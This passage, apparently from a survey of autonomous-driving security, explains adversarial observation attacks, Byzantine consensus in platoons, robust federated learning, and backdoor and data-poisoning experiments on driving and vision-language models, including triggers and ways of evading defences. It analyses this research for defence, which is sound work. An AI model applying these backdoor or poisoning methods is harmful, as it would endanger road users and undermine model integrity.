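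Defenders can count false alarms in ordinary driving, but *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that the chance of missing an attack is harder to estimate without representative attack data.

### A driving policy that acts on a false state

Kalman filter models usually assume a simple controller that responds in proportion to the error. A learned policy can respond abruptly, so a few centimetres of error might make the car pass an obstacle on the wrong side. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this by adding an adversary to a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning. Without the adversary, a car in state s takes an action a according to its policy π. The world moves to a new state s′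 with probability p(s′|s, a), and the car receives a reward R. The value of the policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

The adversary replaces the true state s with a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all positions within 20 centimetres of the true one. The policy chooses its action for ŝ, but the next state depends on s and that action. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that uses a slightly wrong satellite position to plan a path past a wall and drives into the wall.

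The worst-case value W(s) is what the policy still earns against the most harmful adversary. It satisfies

W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)].

The false state appears only in the policy and the true state only in the physics. If p is known, a computer can find W by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

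This evaluates a given policy but doesn't find the best one. In an ordinary decision process, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example where this is false. The adversary misreports the states so that the normally optimal policy always acts wrongly and earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random regardless of the reports still earns something. They also prove that sometimes no policy that decides from the current observation alone is best in every state, so a designer has to choose which states to protect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a follow-up, notes that the 2020 paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving the full problem, and instead alternates between training a policy and training an adversary.

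### What robust training can guarantee

The main guarantee limits how much an attack can reduce the policy's value. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for a permitted false one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Zhang and colleagues prove that this reduction is at most c × D, where c = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × Rmax and Rmax is the largest possible magnitude of the reward. They therefore train the policy with a penalty for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly.

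The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, c is about 19,800 × Rmax, though no attack could reduce the total reward by more than 200 × Rmax. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 1%. For a deterministic policy, D is 1 if a permitted error changes its action, which makes the bound uninformative. A small D also doesn't guarantee good driving. A policy that ignored its position sensor would have a D of 0 for position errors but might still hit the wall.

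Training with the penalty helped when Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated walking and hopping robots against five kinds of attack, all limited to small errors. The table shows average rewards for a standard learning method and one version of the robust method.

| Simulated robot | Training | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
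| Hopper | Robust | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | Standard | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d | Robust | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Standard | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Robust | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors barely affected the standard policies, but errors of the same maximum size chosen by an attacker reduced their reward by more than three-quarters. The robust policies kept far more of their reward, although the hopping robot's policy still lost 60%. Simply adding attacked observations to the training, as developers do for image classifiers, ruined the walking and hopping policies even without an attack.

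A policy that survives these attacks may still fail under others. On the video game Pong, one robustly trained policy kept a perfect score under attack, but the certification method could not prove that any of its actions would stay the same. Another version of the training gives provable limits on how far an action can shift, though only for errors inside the permitted set.

The assumption that fits the drifting position worst is the size of that set. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) observes that most related research keeps the false state within a small fixed distance of the true one. An attacker who shifts the estimate by 4 centimetres at a time moves it outside a 20-centimetre set after half a second, and the guarantee then no longer applies. To cover the whole drift, the designer would need a set more than a metre wide, and a sensible policy has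 to act differently at different points within it.

Unlike most of the filter theory, the model doesn't require linear physics. But computing the worst case exactly requires the transition probabilities, which nobody has for city traffic. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far observations may deviate before a policy's value falls below an acceptable minimum. Its method handles tens of thousands of states, far fewer than the number of possible images from a small camera. Robustness to false observations also doesn't protect against changes in the world. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that a policy with smooth responses may still fail if the dynamics change after it has acted. For example, a car that tolerates errors in its measured position may still skid on a road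 more slippery than any in its training.

### Attack plans over driving modes

Many planners use a finite state machine, which divides driving into modes, such as keeping to a lane, overtaking and stopping, with rules for moving between them. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) consider an attacker who wants to force the machine into a chosen bad mode as soon as possible. If the attacker could always dictate the next action, they would only need to find the shortest path to that mode. Because the attacker in the paper succeeds only some of the time, they need a policy giving the best action to aim for in every mode.

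Let q be the probability that the attacker, in a given mode, can fool the models into a chosen action. With probability 1 − q, the attack has no effect and the car drives normally. The chance of reaching mode s′ next is therefore (1 − q) times the chance that normal driving leads there, plus q if the chosen action leads there. This defines another Markov decision process, in which the attacker makes the decisions. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target mode, and the discount factor makes earlier arrival worth more. Standard methods then calculate the attacker's best policy.

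In the paper's example, the car is keeping to its lane and the attacker wants it to stop. The car can reach the stopped mode from either the decelerating mode or the parking mode. Suppose, for illustration, that the car has four equally likely actions in each of these two modes, and one of them stops it. If the attacker can force a stop with probability 0.6 while the car decelerates, the chance of a stop at the next step is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. If the probability is only 0.2 while it parks, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. All else being equal, the attacker should make the car decelerate. Choi and colleagues write that the attacker favours the route with the smaller success probability, but their equation gives the opposite result, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

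The attacker's best choice in lane keeping thus depends on how easily the models in other modes can be fooled. If parking relies on satellite positioning and deceleration relies on engine data, a weakness in either source changes the best attack on a car in lane keeping, even if lane keeping uses neither. A manufacturer that tests each mode separately could miss this dependence.

How a car is tuned also affects what an attacker must do to stop it. A car that brakes readily for hazards will slow down for one small phantom obstacle, and the attacker can then bring it to a stop. A car tuned to keep moving will drive around the phantom, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. Tuning a car to keep moving protects it from needless stops, but may also make it slower to brake for a real pedestrian.

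Choi and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no measurements from a vehicle or driving simulator. Their attacker knows the complete state machine and every success probability, but only a little about the learned models. An outsider might infer a car's main modes by watching it, but is unlikely to infer the probabilities. An end-to-end driving model may have no explicit modes. Their attack model does not assume linearity, but it assumes that each attack either succeeds or fails completely, whereas a real attack might cause a third action that nobody intended.

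Choi and colleagues note that faking emergency radio signals is riskier for the attacker than faking an obstacle, but their simple reward also ignores this risk. The calculated policy may therefore choose a risky attack over a safer one that works almost as well. An analyst could subtract a penalty from the reward for the risk of each attempt.

Repeated attempts are harder to model. If each attempt independently has a 0.2 probability of success, at least one in ten will succeed 89% of the time. But if the camera correctly ignores a phantom in one frame, it will probably ignore nearly the same phantom in the next, so ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. The attacker in the model can also keep trying for as long as necessary, because no detector adds up the failed attempts.

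## Mathematical models of groups with dishonest members

A vehicle that sends false messages can mislead the vehicles that cooperate with it by radio, even if their own sensors and software work perfectly. Suppose five cars must agree on a speed to form a platoon, a closely spaced line. Four are honest and propose 24, 25, 25 and 26 m/s. The fifth proposes 40 m/s, or 144 km/h. Mathematical models show how many dishonest members such a group can tolerate and what its honest members can still guarantee.

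### Agreeing on a speed

Under the simplest rule, each car adopts the average of all five proposals. That average is 28 m/s, which is faster than any honest car proposed. If the cars repeat this while the liar keeps sending 40, the second average is 30.4 and the tenth is 38.4. With this rule, a single member that never changes its value eventually brings all the others to that value.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a rule that prevents this. The designers first choose F, the number of liars they want to tolerate. Each vehicle then drops the F highest of the received values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest of the values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own. With F = 1, the first round goes as follows.

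| Own speed (m/s) | Values received | Values dropped | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25, 25, 26, 40 | 40 | 25.0 |
| 25 (two cars) | 24, 25, 26, 40 | 24, 40 | 25.3 |
| 26 | 24, 25, 25, 40 | 24, 40 | 25.3 |

The honest cars now differ by 0.3 m/s instead of 2, and if the liar keeps sending 40, they settle at 25.3 m/s. Three honest cars have also dropped an honest value, 24, because they can't tell which extreme value is false.

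If there are no more than F liars, this rule keeps every honest vehicle within the range of the honest starting values. A false value above all the honest ones must be among the F highest, so every honest vehicle drops it. Any false value that isn't dropped lies between honest values, so it can't pull the average outside their range. The guarantee holds for any pattern of radio links, even one in which the vehicles never reach agreement.

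The liar can still influence the result within that range. By sending a steady 26, it would raise the final speed in the example to 25.4. LeBlanc and colleagues write that the dishonest member in their simulation of a 14-member network could bring the group to any value within the range of the honest members' starting values. For two platoons merging at 20 and 30 m/s, the guarantee would allow any speed in between.

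### Contradictory messages

The fifth car could also send 40 to one car and 10 to another. LeBlanc and colleagues call a member that can do this "Byzantine", and call one that may lie but sends the same value to everyone "malicious". The malicious model suits broadcast radio, because all receivers pick up the same signal. If cars send a separate message to each vehicle, a dishonest one can be Byzantine.

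The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes an army whose generals have to agree on a plan although some are traitors. With unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3F + 1 members to tolerate F liars, so a group of three can't tolerate even one.

Suppose a lead car sends "brake" or "continue" to two followers, which then compare what they received. The first follower receives "brake", but the second reports "continue". Either the second follower is lying or the leader sent contradictory orders, and the first follower can't tell which. It has to obey the leader, because the leader may be honest. If the leader is the liar, the second follower obeys "continue" for the same reason, so one honest car brakes and the other doesn't.

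Adding a third follower solves the problem. Each follower tells the other two which order it received from the leader, then obeys the majority of the three orders it has heard. If one follower is the liar, each honest follower still hears the correct order twice. If the leader is the liar, all three followers report honestly, so they hear the same three orders and make the same choice.

Vehicles can settle for approximately equal speeds, but this doesn't reduce the number of members required. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, also drop extreme values before averaging, and their algorithm needs 3F + 1 members when messages arrive within a known time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, a vehicle can't distinguish a slow member from a silent one, and their algorithm for this case needs more than 5F members, so at least six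 cars are needed to tolerate one liar.

### How many links a platoon needs

These results assume that every member can reach every other. A long platoon can't rely on this, so LeBlanc and colleagues ask which patterns of links are sufficient. Their rule can fail even when every vehicle is honest. For example, suppose eight vehicles form two groups of four, one travelling at 24 m/s and the other at 26 m/s. Each vehicle has links to everyone in its own group and to two vehicles in the other. With F = 2, every vehicle drops both values from the other group as extremes, so none changes speed. The network looks well connected because splitting it would require removing five vehicles, but no vehicle receives enough values from outside its group.

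LeBlanc and colleagues therefore call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member that receives values from r or more members outside that group. Since a vehicle drops at most F values on each side, it needs F + 1 honest values from outside its group to be sure of keeping one. With up to F Byzantine members, the honest members are certain to agree if and only if the network they form on their own is (F + 1)-robust.

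Five fully connected cars with one liar pass this test. In any split of the four honest cars into two groups, the smaller group has at most two members, so each of them receives values from at least the required F + 1 = 2 honest cars outside the group. With two liars, the test fails because only three honest cars remain, and each receives values from only two other honest cars when three are required.

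A platoon in which each vehicle receives data only from the one ahead fails the test. If the third car sends a false value and F = 0, the fourth car accepts it and passes the error to every car behind. With F = 1, the fourth car discards the only value it receives whenever that value differs from its own, so it never adjusts its speed to the group. No choice of F solves this, because the fourth car has no other source of information.

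A platoon can tolerate more faulty vehicles when each vehicle has more links. Pirani, Hashemi and colleagues (2018), in *Resilient Estimation and Control on k-Nearest Neighbor Platoons*, study platoons in which each vehicle exchanges values with k vehicles ahead and k behind. They calculate that agreement can be guaranteed only if no vehicle has more than (k − 1)/2 faulty neighbours, rounded down. The limit is zero for k = 1 and one for k = 3, and in a simulated platoon of ten with one faulty vehicle, k = 3 was enough. The short-range radio they consider reaches about 1,000 metres, so listening only to the car ahead is more a design choice than a limit of the radio.

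Their calculation treats every such platoon as k-robust, which can't be true for large k. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a network of n members can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, so ten vehicles can't be 7-robust however many links they have. The case of ten vehicles with k = 3 is within this limit.

Links also fail without an attacker. Pirani and colleagues point out that when vehicles estimate each other's states, one that stops receiving data can be treated as another faulty member. If a lorry blocks a radio signal, the platoon may therefore be unable to tolerate a dishonest member as well. Brief losses may matter less. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine of every ten steps of their simulation, the honest members still reached agreement, but more slowly.

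Two other approaches need fewer direct links. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, let members relay values through their neighbours, which reduces the connectivity required but makes values arrive at different times. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) instead gives each vehicle a stream of noisy evidence about which neighbours to trust. Its simulation merges two platoons of five with three malicious vehicles present and links to only two vehicles on each side. The trust scores come from assumed distributions averaging 0.60 for honest vehicles and 0.43 for malicious ones, so the simulation can't show whether a real car could obtain such evidence.

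All these limits count identities, so an attacker with three valid certificates counts as three liars.

### Learning from a fleet's updates

A fleet that trains a model together through federated learning faces a similar problem. A server sends the current parameters θ to n vehicles. Each vehicle i calculates gᵢ, the gradient of the model's error on its own recordings with respect to θ, and sends back gᵢ but not the recordings. The server averages the gradients and replaces θ with θ − α(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where α is again the step size. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes this standard procedure and its sensitivity to Byzantine members.

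One dishonest vehicle can completely control the average of the group's updates. Suppose four honest vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and the attacker wants the average of all five values to be −1. The honest values add up to 4, so the attacker sends −9. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no fixed weighting of the updates prevents this, because an attacker can always send a value large enough to outweigh the rest.

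The coordinate-wise median replaces the average of each parameter with the middle value. In the example, the median is 1.0 whether the attacker sends −9 or −9,000. As long as fewer than half the vehicles send false values, the median stays within the range of the honest values. But because the method treats each parameter separately, the combined result may be an update that no vehicle sent.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, selects one complete update. If F of the n vehicles may be dishonest, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − F − 2 closest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. With five vehicles and F = 1, each update has two such neighbours. In the example, the totals are 0.01 for each update of 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and for 1.1, and about 198 for −9, so Krum selects 1.0.

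Krum's guarantee requires n > 2F + 2, so a group of five vehicles can include one dishonest vehicle, and a group of 100 can include 48. This is a larger share than in Byzantine agreement because the model assumes a trusted server that makes one decision for everybody. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent estimates of the same gradient and that their scatter is small compared with the size of that gradient.

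Using a single update wastes most of the fleet's work. *PIRATE* (2019), a proposal for distributed learning over mobile networks, describes a variant called Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates to speed up learning. It also warns that Krum may not scale well. The server has to compare every pair of updates, or almost 500,000 pairs per round for 1,000 vehicles.

### Small changes that add up

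Krum and the median work well against an attacker who sends −9, but a careful attacker would send a less conspicuous value. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) shows that limited changes to many parameters can disrupt training or plant a backdoor, and reports that the attack evaded all defences that existed at the time.

In a simplified example, suppose 20 of 100 vehicles are dishonest, and the honest updates to each parameter scatter independently around the correct value with a standard deviation of s. The dishonest vehicles all send the same update, 0.5s too low in every parameter. Many honest values differ from the correct value by more than 0.5s.

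Two honest updates have independent errors, so the squared distance between them averages 2s² per parameter. The squared distance from a false update to an honest one averages only 1.25s² per parameter, and the false updates are identical to one another. Krum therefore selects a false update, which is wrong by 0.5s in every parameter. The median shifts by about 0.32s and the plain average by only 0.1s, so both defences do worse here than plain averaging. Over many rounds, the false errors accumulate because they all point the same way, while honest errors tend to cancel out.

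One defence is to reduce the random scatter that makes the attacker's error hard to detect. If each vehicle sends an average of its gradients over 100 rounds, and the correct gradient changes little in that time, the scatter falls to a tenth of its original size. A steady error of 0.5s would then be five standard deviations from the correct value, and the attacker would have to make it ten times smaller to remain as hard to detect as before. This limits the damage per round but doesn't eliminate it, and it makes the model respond more slowly to new data. Experiments on driving models are needed to measure how much damage remains in practice.

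Averaging updates over time doesn't remove the differences that arise because honest vehicles drive on different roads. A car in a snowy town and one in a desert city send different updates in every round. Suppose three honest vehicles each encounter a different rare hazard, and their updates to three parameters are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from any of them. Krum would tend to select an update from the largest group of similar vehicles and discard the one from the snowy town, even though that update may be the most useful to the fleet.

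In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) observe that most defences assume members have identical data, and design attacks that defeat those defences when the data differ. In their remedy, the server mixes the updates at random into small groups, averages each group, and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates. They prove that training converges under stated assumptions, and report that combining this averaging with such a rule worked against challenging attacks.

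Group size matters because one false update can corrupt a whole group's average. With 20 liars among 100 vehicles, groups of two could leave 20 of 50 averages corrupted, which Krum can still tolerate. Groups of three could leave 20 of 34 corrupted, which is a majority.

### Signed messages and true ones

Digital signatures make contradictory messages much easier to detect. In the example of the lead car and two followers, the followers can exchange the signed orders and find the leader's signature on both "brake" and "continue". They know that the leader lied, and can both apply a rule fixed in advance, such as braking. Lamport and colleagues prove that if nobody can forge signatures, honest members can agree no matter how many others lie, provided messages between the honest members still get through.

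But the cars can still agree on a false value, because the liar can sign 40 m/s and send it to everyone. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss faulty input devices. Their method can ensure that all processors use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. They recommend several separate devices for important inputs. Separate devices help only if their faults are independent, because five honest cars with the same calibration error in their speed sensors would agree on a wrong speed.

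A receiving car therefore needs evidence about a message's content as well as its sender. It can use radar to check the reported speed of the car ahead, and it can compare shared detections with its own sensor data. These checks are hardest when sharing is most useful. For example, if a parked van hides a pedestrian from the car, the car has no measurement of its own to test a signed report that the road is clear.

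## Experiments that corrupt the training data or the model

An attacker who corrupts a model during training doesn't need to be near the vehicle when the model fails, and the same fault reaches every vehicle that receives the model. Most experiments on such attacks plant a backdoor, since ordinary tests would probably catch broader damage.

### How a backdoor forms

Suppose a developer trains a sign classifier on 10,000 images, and an attacker has added a yellow square to 100 of the stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. At first the model classifies these 100 images as stop signs, which doesn't match their labels, so the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Linking red octagons to speed limits would make the model misclassify hundreds of ordinary stop signs. Linking the square to speed limits matches all 100 false labels without affecting the other 9,900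 images, which contain no square. The model therefore learns the false connection and stays accurate on ordinary signs.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, divides the training objective into a clean loss and a trigger loss. In a common form, training looks for the parameters that minimise

Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ L(f(T(x)), t).

L measures the error of the model f. The first sum covers clean samples, each with an input x and a correct output y. The second covers poisoned samples, where T adds the trigger and t is the output the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how much the second sum counts. An attacker who controls the training can choose λ, while one who can only contribute data gets a similar effect by adding more poisoned samples.

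Each part of the objective has its own measure. Clean performance is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the attacker's output. This rate is hard to interpret without the same test on a clean model, because a clean model may sometimes make the same error. Some researchers also count false activations, in which an input without the trigger produces the attacker's output.

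### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues attacked DriveVLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about images from six cameras around a car. Their trigger combines graffiti, which an image generator paints onto walls in the scene, with a question that a translator has turned from English into Chinese. The attacker wants the model to insert a fixed text into its answer when both are present.

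The team kept the original model fixed and trained a small set of added parameters on data that was 2.5%, 5% or 10% poisoned. They also trained versions with only one part of the trigger, and one with a simple image patch like the one in *BadNets*. The table gives success rates for the larger of two model sizes.

| Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 95% | 100% |
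| Chinese only | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Simple image patch | 30% | 35% | 45% |

(The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 90% at 10% poisoning, but 90% is the average over the three shares.)

Activating the backdoor depends almost entirely on the change of language. A vandal with a spray can could rarely activate it, because the car's software would also have to query the model in Chinese. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the team used about 20 triggered questions per test, too few to rank triggers that perform similarly. The combined trigger caused no false activations in the larger model, but that test used ordinary samples, so it doesn't show whether a Chinese question alone would activate the combined backdoor.

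The results only partly support Wang, Liang and colleagues' further claim that the backdoor improves the model's ordinary answers. BLEU-1, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to between 58.7 and 67.2, but ROUGE-L, another such measure, fell from 70.7 to between 67.9 and 69.8. At 10% poisoning, the three rival attacks also raised BLEU-1, so the gain may come from the fine-tuning and have little to do with this trigger. A developer who monitored only such scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. However, the scores don't measure driving, and the experiment doesn't show whether a false answer would change the car's path.

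### A rider who vanishes from the predicted future

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) traced the error as far as the planned path. They attacked VaViM, an open-source world model (a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop). VaViM predicts video from a car's front camera, and a second model, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to produce waypoints.

The team used eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. VaViM receives the first four frames and predicts the last four. To poison a clip, the team inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the rider disappears. They did not need to alter any labels, because in video prediction the later frames serve as the labels. They adjusted the rider's size and lighting to suit each scene, including rain and night. After fine-tuning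 VaViM on a mixture of clean and poisoned clips, they froze it and trained VaVAM on correct driving paths only.

They then tested the models on clips in which the yellow rider appeared in all four input frames and the correct response was to slow down or stop.

| Share poisoned | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Car keeps going | Both | Path error on clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 37.2 |
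| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 33.7 |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 33.8 |

Path error was slightly lower after poisoning, so a test on clean clips would not have revealed the attack. Even without an attacker, the clean VaViM in the first row lost the rider in almost a fifth of the clips, and the car kept going in about two-thirds of those. With 5% poisoning, the car kept going in 93% of the clips in which the rider vanished. VaVAM evidently relies heavily on the predicted future, whether poisoning or an ordinary error made it wrong.

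Other objects also triggered the backdoor. A rider in blue disappeared in 34.2% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. Shuai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model responds mainly to the yellow rider, but failures this frequent could also expose the attack, since a developer testing the model on ordinary cyclists might notice that a third of them disappeared. The comparison is incomplete because the team gives no rates for the clean model on these two objects.

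Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one open-source pipeline, using front-camera clips, a single trigger and no closed-loop planner. They classified each response from the predicted waypoints, so no real or simulated car drove towards a rider. In a closed-loop test, the car would receive new frames as it approached and might recover, but the rider would remain in view and could keep activating the backdoor. A vehicle with LiDAR might detect the rider independently of the camera.

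### Movements as triggers

An older experiment did run in a closed loop. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) simulated 21 vehicles on a circular road 230 metres long, where small differences between human drivers grow into waves of stopping and starting. They used reinforcement learning to train one automated car's controller to smooth out these waves.

The attacker in this experiment drives the car in front and wants the automated car to hit it, to claim on the insurance. The trigger is a combination of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. The team collected 80,000 pairs of traffic states and correct actions, added 800 poisoned pairs and retrained the controller. In the poisoned pairs, the automated car travels at about 4 m/s, the car ahead travels at about 2 m/s, and the gap is about 2.4 metres. The correct action is to brake, but these pairs give an acceleration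 of about 0.66 m/s².

When the attacker slowed down to create this situation, the automated car crashed in all 20 runs. In the same situation the original controller braked at about 3 m/s² and avoided the collision. Without the trigger, the average reward was 468.2 for the corrupted controller and 469.2 for the original. A second backdoor made the car slow down and speed up at chosen moments, which brought the traffic waves back.

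The result shows the whole path from poisoned data to a collision, but in a very simple simulation. The cars moved at about 14 km/h, and the controller got its positions and speeds directly from the simulator rather than from a camera, which could misread them. A separate emergency brake might have overridden the command to accelerate.

Newer work uses more complicated models and triggers. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) attacks end-to-end driving models that learn from a fixed set of recorded drives. This kind of training is easier to poison than learning by trial and error. The trigger is a coordinated manoeuvre by several other vehicles. The attack worked on three learning algorithms, but was weaker when two attacking cars had to coordinate braking and overtaking. It affected normal driving more in difficult environments, so testing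 there may give a developer some warning.

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can reliably control what the policy observes. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, consider this assumption fragile outside simulation, where policies commonly combine several kinds of input. They used small printed patches to activate a backdoor in a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, and report that their attack outperformed earlier ones and preserved normal performance. This makes a physical trigger more plausible, though a small robot is very different from a car in traffic.

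### Poisoned updates from a fleet

In federated learning, the server receives the vehicles' updates but can't inspect the recordings behind them. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage a few malicious vehicles can do. Their model predicts a car's path as 17 points from a single camera image. They divided 72,000 images from European roads among 40 simulated vehicles, four of them malicious, and trained the model for 30 rounds. In each round, the server chose ten vehicles at random to send updates.

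The team tried two main attacks. In the first, called FLStealth, dishonest vehicles send updates that make the model perform as badly as possible while staying close to an honest update. In the second, they plant a backdoor by adding a red square to 30% of their images and changing the last five points of the path so that the car turns right. A tenth of the vehicles are dishonest, so only about 3% of all images contain the square.

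The table shows the model's average path error with plain averaging and with four defences. Multi-Krum is the variant of Krum that averages several updates. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one calculated by the server. Loss Defence tests each update on the server's own images and removes the worst, and LossFusion adds a similar test after averaging.

| Server's method | No attack | FLStealth | Backdoor, no square | Backdoor, with square |
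|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.11 | about 340 billion | 3.19 | 3.52 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 4.69 | 3.24 | 3.30 |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 484 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| Loss Defence | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.28 |

Testing updates on the server's images stopped FLStealth, because that attack has to increase the error. It worked less well against the backdoor, which leaves the error on clean images low. Loss Defence reduced the extra error caused by the red square from 0.33 to 0.19. Garg and colleagues call this defence effective in their results but write in the discussion that the backdoor evaded every defence.

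The contradiction arises partly because the attack changes only five of the 17 points, so a dangerous turn adds little to the average error. Multi-Krum appears to have the best result, with an extra error of only 0.06, but the team inspected its predictions and found that the path still turned when the square was present. A count of how often the car turned would have been more informative. The team also photographed a person on a road holding up the pattern on a computer screen. With LossFusion in use, the predicted path turned right, away from the intended direction, but this was a single scene.

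The set-up also favoured the defences. They received the correct number of dishonest vehicles as an input, and the random division of images made honest vehicles' data unusually similar. Honest updates vary more in a real fleet, which makes a false one harder to detect.

It isn't clear how long such a backdoor lasts. Garg and colleagues argue that getting past the defence once is enough, because every vehicle then starts the next round from a poisoned model. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists limited persistence as a weakness of these attacks, but also describes a method that keeps a backdoor working after the attackers leave. In the experiment, four of the 40 vehicles are dishonest and ten are chosen each round, so at least one dishonest vehicle takes part in about 70% of rounds. The results can't show whether the backdoor would fade if the dishonest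 vehicles stopped taking part.

In some proposed fleets, vehicles exchange models directly, without a central server. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) found that false labels at some vehicles corrupted the models of others several links away. These models detected attacks on the radio network and didn't control driving. The researchers also poisoned the vehicles whose models performed best, but concede that an attacker may not know in advance which those are.

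### Can attackers reach the training data?

Critics often object that these experiments give the attacker access that few real attackers have, and researchers in the field partly agree. *State Backdoor* (2026) notes that earlier backdoors in vision-language-action models required access to the training pipeline, and that changes in the surroundings easily disrupt visible triggers. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) makes a similar criticism of work on vision-language models and proposes an attack that uses only poisoned data.

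An attack that poisons only a small share of the data can still be hard to carry out. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisons only 1% of the demonstrations used to train robots that handle objects. But it also trains one set of added parameters on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, which someone who only contributed data couldn't do.

Shuai and colleagues note that developers often adapt world models from outside driving logs, open-source models or third-party pipelines. Each source gives an attacker different powers.

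Someone who contributes to a public dataset can alter recordings but can't control the training. *BadDreamer* fits this case best, and its 5% version needed only 1,500 edited images. A checksum can show that a dataset was changed after publication, but not that a recording was already false when the publisher accepted it. Large collections are harder to poison because the attacker must alter a certain share of the data, and 2.5% of 10 million clips is 250,000. Fine-tuning sets are often much smaller, and a developer who selects rare scenes for them could unknowingly raise the poisoned share.

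A labelling contractor can usually change labels but not images, so a dishonest employee would need a trigger that already occurs in the recordings, such as riders in yellow. The DriveVLM attack required more access, because it changed the image, the question and the answer together. Automatic labelling removes the contractor but makes the labelling model a target. Video world models learn to predict later frames without labels, so the main concern for them is corrupted recordings.

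An attacker who trains a model and offers its weights for download has the most freedom, because they control all the training data and the objective. *Stop-and-Go* assumes this kind of attacker, who gives the user a finished model. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on clean data, this may not fully remove the backdoor.

The objection is therefore strongest for a company that records its own drives, controls its labelling and trains its own models. It is weaker for a developer who builds on downloaded models, and weaker still for federated learning, where every participating vehicle contributes to the training. Garg and colleagues report that Toyota and Ford have explored federated learning for tasks such as object detection and predicting turn signals. Even in federated learning, an attacker has to take control of a vehicle's software or stage scenes for its cameras. The experiments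 measure what happens once an attacker has access, but don't estimate how often attackers get it.

### Filtering data and repairing models

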